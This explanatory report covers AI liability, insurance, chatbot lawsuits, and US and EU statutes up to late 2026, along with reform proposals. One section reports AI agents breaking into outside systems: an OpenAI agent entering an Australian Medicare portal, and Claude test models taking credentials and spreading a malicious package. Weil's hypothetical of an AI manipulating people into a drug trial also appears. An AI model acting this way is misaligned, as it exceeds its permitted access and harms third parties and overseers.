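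AIUC's method is closer to that of the old boiler insurers, because it tests AI agents before it pays any claims. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. AIUC's certification is new, so there is little claims data to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Harbor plans to go further by intervening while an agent is working. It had raised only $10 million by October 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

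In November the cyber insurer Cowbell began selling a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy can pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. These terms matter only to businesses that have set limits for their agents, and covering failures of those limits does not amount to requiring businesses to set them.

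Insurers may be concentrating on the risks where they can improve safety least. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurance to do little for safety when risks are small or a product injures its own buyers, because customers already avoid bad products. He sees more potential for insurance to improve safety where catastrophes would hurt outsiders, since market pressure does little to prevent them. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, but this part of his argument is unfavorable to most AI policies now on sale, which mainly cover ordinary failures such as wrong answers, leaked data and copyright infringement.

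### Cover for companies that build AI

Developers of the most advanced models have much less insurance than they might need. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright suit. Separate AI policies from specialist insurers cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer, and Testudo does not cover developers.

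OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive sets money aside for claims, but there is no outsider with money at risk who could insist on safeguards. If the captive passed some of the risk to a reinsurer, the reinsurer might insist on them.

Developers also limit their liability to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap it at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some copyright claims. This weakens insurers' influence too. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But if a customer had paid OpenAI $50,000 in that period and a faulty model caused a $5 million loss, the insurer might be able to recover only $50,000 under the contract. The insurer's claim would then give OpenAI little financial reason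 to correct the fault.

Insurers may be unable to examine the most capable models. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites, found that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access and public tests had become too easy.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI. A reactor accident happens in one known place, while a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Losses are therefore harder to insure, but inspection need not be harder, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, far fewer than there are nuclear plants. These companies lack the shared financial liability that makes utilities care about one another's safety, and no American regulator can shut down a model as readily as the NRC shut Peach Bottom. Some scholars would make insurance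 compulsory for these developers.

### Safeguards that insurers have brought about so far

By late 2026 insurers had changed which AI losses they might refuse to pay for, but there was little evidence that they had changed how companies build or use AI. AIUC's certification is the most plausible exception, because a company has to pass tests to get insured. But ElevenLabs may have wanted the certificate mainly to reassure its customers, and might have added the same protections without an insurer.

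CSIS blames insurers' weak influence on a lack of trustworthy inspections. A sponsor of its paper promotes licensed private verifiers for AI. Better inspections would help, but insurers also need a reason to insist on them. Cyber insurers began widely requiring multi-factor authentication only after heavy losses from ransomware. If AI insurers behave the same way, they may not require specific safeguards until they have suffered similar losses.

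## AI lawsuits and AI safety statutes so far

Insurers had prompted few AI safeguards by late 2026, but chatbot companies had added several while facing lawsuits, official inquiries and new laws. The first prominent suit concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

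### Chatbot lawsuits and new safeguards

| Date | Lawsuits | Laws and official inquiries | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | – | Character.AI announces a pop-up link to a suicide helpline and limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue the company | Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a more restricted model for teenagers |
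| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | OpenAI publishes planned safeguards |
| September 2025 | Three more families sue Character Technologies | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies, and the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | – | California enacts a companion-chatbot law | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
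| January 2026 | Garcia and other families agree to settle | California's law takes effect | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting likely minors |
| June to September 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Florida's attorney general calls for a chatbot liability law | The state asks a court to bar ChatGPT for minors |

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit the same day with a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days later. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is off, limit sensitive content and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

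The suit was only one source of pressure during those weeks. The attorneys general had sent their warning the day before the suit. The FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing came in mid-September, and California's legislature passed its chatbot bill around the same time.

Meta's chatbots offer a rough comparison, because no prominent lawsuit at the time blamed them for a child's suicide. In mid-August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. About two weeks later Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. Press coverage and political attention can therefore produce a quick response without a similar lawsuit. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its limit on under-18s, though a company defending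 lawsuits has good reason not to credit the lawsuits for such a change.

But the lawsuits generated much of that attention. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. The safeguards probably came sooner because of the suits, but the dates don't show how much sooner.

OpenAI introduced parental controls even though it also had a legal reason to hesitate. In negligence cases, courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the original design was careless. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict liability claims, so the Raines may be able to present the controls as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

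Only some families use optional parental controls, and parents who see no danger have little reason to link accounts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after the controls became available. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, and said the family had never worried about the technology. Age estimation does not depend on parents, but it can misclassify a teenager as an adult.

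### Products, speech and platform immunity

Strict liability applies to defective products, so chatbot companies have argued that they provide a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated Character.AI as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called this a "punt". The company and Google then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her rulings.

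Companies might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defense looks weaker for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. But *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) seems to go too far in reporting that courts had rejected it for chatbots. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, and National Law Review still described it in May 2026 as an argument that AI companies might make.

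Plaintiffs must also show what a safer design would have been. The Raines say OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. National Law Review suggests the usual test may fit AI poorly, because no programmer writes a model's individual answers and developers often can't explain them. This problem matters less for safeguards outside the model, such as age checks, alerts to parents and a rule that ends a conversation.

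Plaintiffs can use chat logs to show exactly what a chatbot wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. In response to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Toolmakers and cigarette companies made similar arguments about their customers, but juries may be less receptive when the customer was a child.

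The causal link is even less direct when a user harms someone else. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argued that ChatGPT is not a product.

### Suits against OpenAI in late 2026

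A California court combined 12 ChatGPT cases in February 2026. By December 1 there were 33, and Judge Ethan Schulman had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If he rules for OpenAI that it is a service, the families suing would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence. In July, the families' lawyers expected at least 50 cases. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

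One court has ordered a specific safeguard, though only for a single user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman he had allegedly threatened, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the danger, the day before she sued. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

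States are asking for much broader changes. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then asked for an order that would keep OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would work much like a mandate, but would apply only to OpenAI.

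Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking, collection of children's data, and agents that broke into outside systems. Several of these harms are too small or too hard to trace for one person to sue over. As in the tobacco cases, a state that sues over deception does not have to prove what caused each person's injury. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims and may reach different conclusions.

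Wrong answers usually cost people much less. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Jake Moffatt, the customer, won about 800 Canadian dollars. His claim was simple and the tribunal was cheap to use, but most people who lose that much would probably not pursue it.

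### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

A car crash usually leaves better evidence of its cause than a conversation does. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said he alone was to blame.

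Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, and should have monitored drivers' attention more closely. The NTSB had recommended both kinds of safeguard to carmakers in 2017. The plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of those damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

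The main safeguard came before the trial, in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars after a long NHTSA investigation and updated their software to give inattentive drivers stronger warnings. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering feature with new cars in the United States. The verdict may have contributed, but a California judge had recently found the name "Autopilot" misleading, which put Tesla's license to sell cars in the state at risk. Tesla also wanted more customers to pay for its advanced system.

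### Trials over the design of social media

Families and schools began suing social media companies before they sued chatbot makers, and those earlier cases show more clearly how a large group of lawsuits can change a product. The plaintiffs blame features such as endless scrolling for depression and other harms among young people. Because the suits target design, judges have often let them proceed despite the companies' Section 230 defense. A California judge sent three cases to trial in November 2025 after rejecting that defense (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

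Snap and TikTok settled the first case before trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the young woman who had sued them $6 million. She did not have to prove that the apps were the only cause of her problems, because the test for causation in California is whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Causation remains disputed in later cases. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about domestic violence in some of the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

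In a separate case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March. The biggest changes came from a suit that other states filed in October 2023. Meta said the states' demands would exceed $1.4 trillion. On August 10 an appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*). The trial began later that month, and within days Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

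Meta's settlement requires age checks, a night-time block and a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. Meta had introduced special teen accounts in 2024, but these only reminded users to leave after an hour. The company will pay $12 billion over ten years. It owes another $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle and make similar changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). That condition reduces Meta's fear of losing teenagers to less restricted apps. The money alone is a modest deterrent, since $1.2 billion a year is about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

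The Meta settlement is the strongest recent evidence that liability can bring about a safeguard. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that lawmakers had long sought a framework like the settlement's but could not require it. Yet the plaintiffs were state officials seeking enormous penalties, and New York was completing its own rules for teenagers' accounts at the same time. The safeguards are also incomplete. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) points out that Meta's recommendation business stays largely intact. An expert also told the Harvard Gazette that a determined teenager could get around the limits (*Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, 2026).

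### What American statutes require

Some AI laws require companies to disclose what they are doing about a risk, while others require a particular safeguard. The table separates these two kinds of duty and includes one voluntary agreement.

| Measure | Starts | Disclosure and outside checks | Specific safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Tell users they are talking to AI; annual reports from July 2027 | A procedure for suicidal users; for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
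| California SB 53, on frontier AI | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | Outside auditors | Internal safety teams, but no particular technical safeguard |

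The companion-chatbot law comes closest to a traditional safety mandate. It also lets an injured user sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum makes it more worthwhile to sue over a small injury. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not human.

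The frontier laws apply mainly to companies that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million even for such an incident. That is 0.1 percent of a $1 billion loss, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to prevent the incident. The limit does not apply to damages victims might win in an ordinary lawsuit.

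State legislators considered stronger duties for AI developers. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

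Schwarcz and Wolff defend California's emphasis on disclosure because it brings the kind of incident reporting they wanted for cyberattacks. Disclosure could also make lawsuits more effective. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a state trying to prove deception can compare those promises with what a company did. But companies may respond by promising less. The audits in Illinois should make broken promises easier to detect, but they will not by themselves strengthen a weak framework.

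The White House accord has no comparable legal force. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to create safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The accord will be easier to judge if its standards are as specific as those in the 2016 agreement on automatic braking.

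### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, a point still undecided in the ChatGPT cases. It also makes defects easier to prove. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it. This could help claimants considerably in countries such as Germany, where courts normally require near certainty.

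The directive also extends the usual ten-year limit on claims to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. Damages can cover medically recognized psychological harm, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected would therefore have to sue under a different law.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those cases easier to prove. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that its fault caused the AI system's output. Industry groups considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the new product rules, while consumer groups wanted stronger protection. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

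Europe's AI Act imposes duties before harm occurs. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, though it leaves them considerable choice about how. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows.

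### Liability proposals in the US Senate

On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it. They argued this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Executives could face criminal penalties even when their companies cannot pay full damages, but prosecutors would usually have to prove what they knew or intended. That may be difficult when an agent does something nobody at the company asked for.

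An earlier bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Families suing over a chatbot would no longer have to show that it is a product, but they would still have to prove that it caused the harm.

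## Proposals for AI harms that ordinary lawsuits miss

Victims must know that an AI system was involved before they can prove that it caused them harm. The families suing chatbot companies had chat logs, but many other victims will have no such records. Even when the cause is clear, some harms are too small, too slow or too large for an ordinary lawsuit.

### Five kinds of harm

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts AI risks by complexity and by how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurers cope best with simple risks, where they can identify the victims and measure the loss. The table below sorts AI harms by the features that matter most to a lawsuit.

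| Harm | Who suffers | How soon | How traceable | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into an outside system | An organization that may have no dealings with the developer | At once, though it may not notice | Mainly through the developer's logs | Modest in the cases known so far |
| A criminal uses AI in an attack | Anyone with money or data | Usually within days | The attack is visible, but AI's part often isn't | From a small theft to a company's collapse |
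| A widely used model has a small bias | A few of the many people it assesses | At once | Only in the totals | Serious for those few |
| A model slowly changes its users | Possibly most users | After years | Hardly at all | Small for each person, perhaps large in total |
| A catastrophe | Thousands or millions of people | Suddenly or gradually | Probably, if investigators and courts still function | More than any company could pay |

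*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal the bank login of someone who never learns that AI was involved. The developer's staff might notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes scams, cyberattacks and other operations that the company's investigators found and disrupted. But if the thief ran a downloaded model on a private computer, the model's developer would have no record of the theft.

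A hiring model with a small bias might assess a million applicants from one ethnic group and select 9.8 percent of them for interviews, when it would have selected 10 percent without the bias. Because of the bias, 2,000 people miss out on an interview, but they cannot be identified among the 902,000 who were rejected. Each rejected applicant has about a 0.2 percent chance of being one of the 2,000, far below the 50 percent that courts usually require.

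People who let an assistant do most of their writing for ten years might gradually lose the skill. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege damage to critical thinking, but a single user would find that as hard to prove as a child would find the loss of a few IQ points to leaded gasoline. Van der Merwe and colleagues add election interference and damage to public information, which may leave nobody with an injury that a court would recognize.

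They also describe a catastrophe in which laboratory researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes and spreads to millions of machines. A worse disaster might kill a million people. At $10 million a death, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the loss would be $10 trillion.

### Break-ins that the victims did not notice

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails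 and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

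According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it saw patients' records. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's "extreme concern". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for its handling of the response.

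On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

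One Claude model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

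Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Services Australia and the two organizations learned what had happened because the developers searched their own records and told them. If a developer had deleted its logs or never searched them, its victims would probably have had nobody to sue. The known incidents come from companies that looked and published what they found, so they are a poor guide to how many there have been.

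### Damages for near misses

Even with full information, Services Australia might have had little to claim beyond the cost of investigating and securing the portal. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for harm from the most advanced AI systems. When a small harm exposes a much larger risk, he would add punitive damages that reflect how much worse the incident could have been.

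Weil would have the law treat the development of advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, because he considers negligence too narrow. After a car crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for negligence, even if those tests were inadequate and it should not have released the model.

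Judges might not make this change on their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and rarely apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. A legislature could make the change by statute.

The punitive damages are meant for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company or leave no working court to hear the case. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial because it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Participants who suffered side effects would receive compensation for their injuries, plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe that a similar but more cunning system might have caused.

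This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion at a time. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, awards of $1 billion each would cover the $1 trillion. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, ten times what they could pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that government approval before release might then be necessary as a backstop.

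Courts would also have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intended). By September it had judged the models' behavior misaligned. If a developer with all the transcripts can change its assessment in six weeks, a jury could easily get it wrong. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods of estimating these risks, but that won't help courts soon.

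The U.S. Constitution may also limit the awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. But it has also let courts consider the harm that was likely to result, so a larger award for a near miss might be constitutional.

The developer may be the only one who knows about a near miss. If disclosing one could cost $1 billion, a developer would have a strong reason to keep quiet or not to look for them. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar reluctance by having NASA handle pilots' reports. Legislators could instead make concealment more expensive than disclosure, for example by reducing punitive damages for developers that report promptly and multiplying them for those that hide an incident.

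In response to worries about innovation, Weil argues that liability would slow a product only when its expected harm came close to its benefits. This assumes that developers can charge for most of those benefits. If a model helps many people who pay little or nothing for it, full liability could keep it off the market even though it is worthwhile, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue about other products.

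### A compulsory mutual insurer

Insurers could in principle act before any near miss. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, proposes a two-step test of when insurance reduces harm. The first step is to check whether something makes companies less careful than they should be, such as too few assets, a race for market share, an expected bailout or overconfident founders. If companies are already careful enough, insurance can do little to reduce harm.

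The second step is to ask whether insurers would prevent enough harm to outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely when they specialize in one industry and sell very large policies to a few customers. It also helps if the customers own the insurer and no competitor can copy its research. Studies of pollution insurance offer some support. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful.

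Trout applies the test to AI and proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion, and developers could not buy it from insurers they own.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurers pool the risk, probably at higher premiums. Trout's contacts in insurance suggested premiums of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year.

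A broader mandate might achieve much less. If every company that built or used AI needed a $100 million policy, insurers would spread their attention over many small customers. They would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own).

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. Insurers can also require particular safeguards without pricing each one. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's business would rise as the developer deployed its models more widely, which might slow a reckless expansion.

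The policy limit is a bigger problem. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth $1 billion a year to society but save an insurer with a $2 billion policy only $2 million a year. Trout argues that above some level of potential loss, higher stakes probably don't lead to much more effort. That is plausible for basic precautions but less so for a safeguard that costs $100 million a year.

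A mutual that covered the whole industry might also prefer low standards. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so a higher standard could expose more of the mutual's members to claims. Strict liability would remove this incentive, which is one reason Trout favors it. The mutual would therefore work better if legislators also adopted the strict liability part of Weil's proposal.

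Trout accepts that insurance works poorly for diffuse, delayed and untraceable harm. If claims arrive decades later, the insurer can't use them to adjust the premiums of the people who caused the harm. Its underwriters may also set low prices now and leave the losses to their successors.

### Paying by probability or from a fund

Proportional liability could cover some harms that fail the 50 percent test. If a lost interview in the hiring example is worth $5,000, the company would owe the 902,000 rejected applicants about $11 each, or $10 million in total. The total is enough to influence the company, but finding and paying every applicant might cost more than the awards. A public agency could instead collect the $10 million as a penalty, which would preserve the incentive but leave the applicants uncompensated.

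Liability for stolen bank logins is harder to assign. If AI raised the number of thefts in a city from 100 to 130, each theft would have a 23 percent chance of being one of the extra 30, but the victims still wouldn't know whose model the thief had used. Dividing damages among developers by market share would charge a developer with strong safeguards as much as a careless competitor of the same size. Most courts rejected market-share liability for asbestos for a similar reason.

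A compensation fund could pay victims of serious cyberattacks whether or not AI was involved. Tran points to vaccine-injury and nuclear compensation schemes as possible models. But vaccination benefits the public in a way that many AI products may not, so Tran questions whether taxpayers should bear the risk. Developers could pay for the fund through a levy.

Trout objects that such funds give companies less reason to take care. The American oil spill fund, for example, relies mostly on a fixed tax per barrel, which, like the flat tax on vaccines, does not reward prevention. Trout would accept such a fund only alongside strict regulation.

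A levy that rose with each developer's risk would answer part of this objection, but AI has no measure of danger as simple as the sulfur emissions that Japan charged for. Charging developers for each reported incident would discourage them from looking for incidents. A fund therefore seems better suited to helping victims than to making AI safer.

### Logs and reporting deadlines

Legislators could make the missing evidence available by requiring developers to record what their agents do on outside systems and to report any unauthorized access to the victim and a public agency within a fixed time. California's and New York's frontier AI laws already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But legislators wrote those laws with catastrophes in mind, and a break-in that injured nobody might not count as a serious incident.

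If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the breach would still have been eight weeks old, and the deadline would never have started if OpenAI hadn't searched its logs. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to search for breaches.

Anthropic's larger review suggests that developers could do this. An automated search for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, first reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A log of the outside systems an agent contacted would be enough for the first stage of such a search. It would also reveal much less than a full transcript, which would reduce the risk to users' privacy that developers might raise as an objection to keeping so many records.

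Organizations also miss reporting deadlines. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI's agent hacked. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency notified Australia's privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, 117 of which it had known about for at least 50 days. Inspections and daily fines for late reports would make a deadline harder to ignore.

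A developer can use logs to identify which accounts took part in an attack, and this may be the only way for a victim to learn that AI was involved. Logs don't help when a criminal runs a downloaded model.

### Permission before release

A licensing system would require developers to get a regulator's permission before building or releasing certain models. Audits are a milder option, in which outside examiners test a model and report their findings but can't necessarily stop its release. Both can address a danger before anyone is hurt.

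Auditors could find the bias in the hiring model if they had enough data. They could not reliably distinguish a pass rate of 9.8 percent from one of 10 percent with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, but they could with a million from each. They could also submit the same application twice with only the name changed, which would reveal some kinds of bias with far fewer applications.

Requiring a license only to release a model would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, because they happened during internal training and testing. The license would have to cover that work too. The licensing system Van der Merwe and colleagues describe includes development.

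Weil objects that, short of a ban, nobody knows how to write rules that would make the most powerful AI systems safe. This is a strong objection to a license that claims to certify a model as safe, but regulators could still require precautions that engineers already understand. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before its tests and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. An inspector could confirm that a company had taken both precautions without knowing how to make the model trustworthy.

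A regulator might also become too sympathetic to the companies it oversees. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits alongside regulation partly because an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. They would generally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, but not as a complete defense.

### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

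The writer Dean Ball would give compliance more weight. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that broad liability could halt software innovation. He points out that vaccine makers and rocket companies have had special protection from lawsuits, and suggests three ways to give AI developers similar protection.

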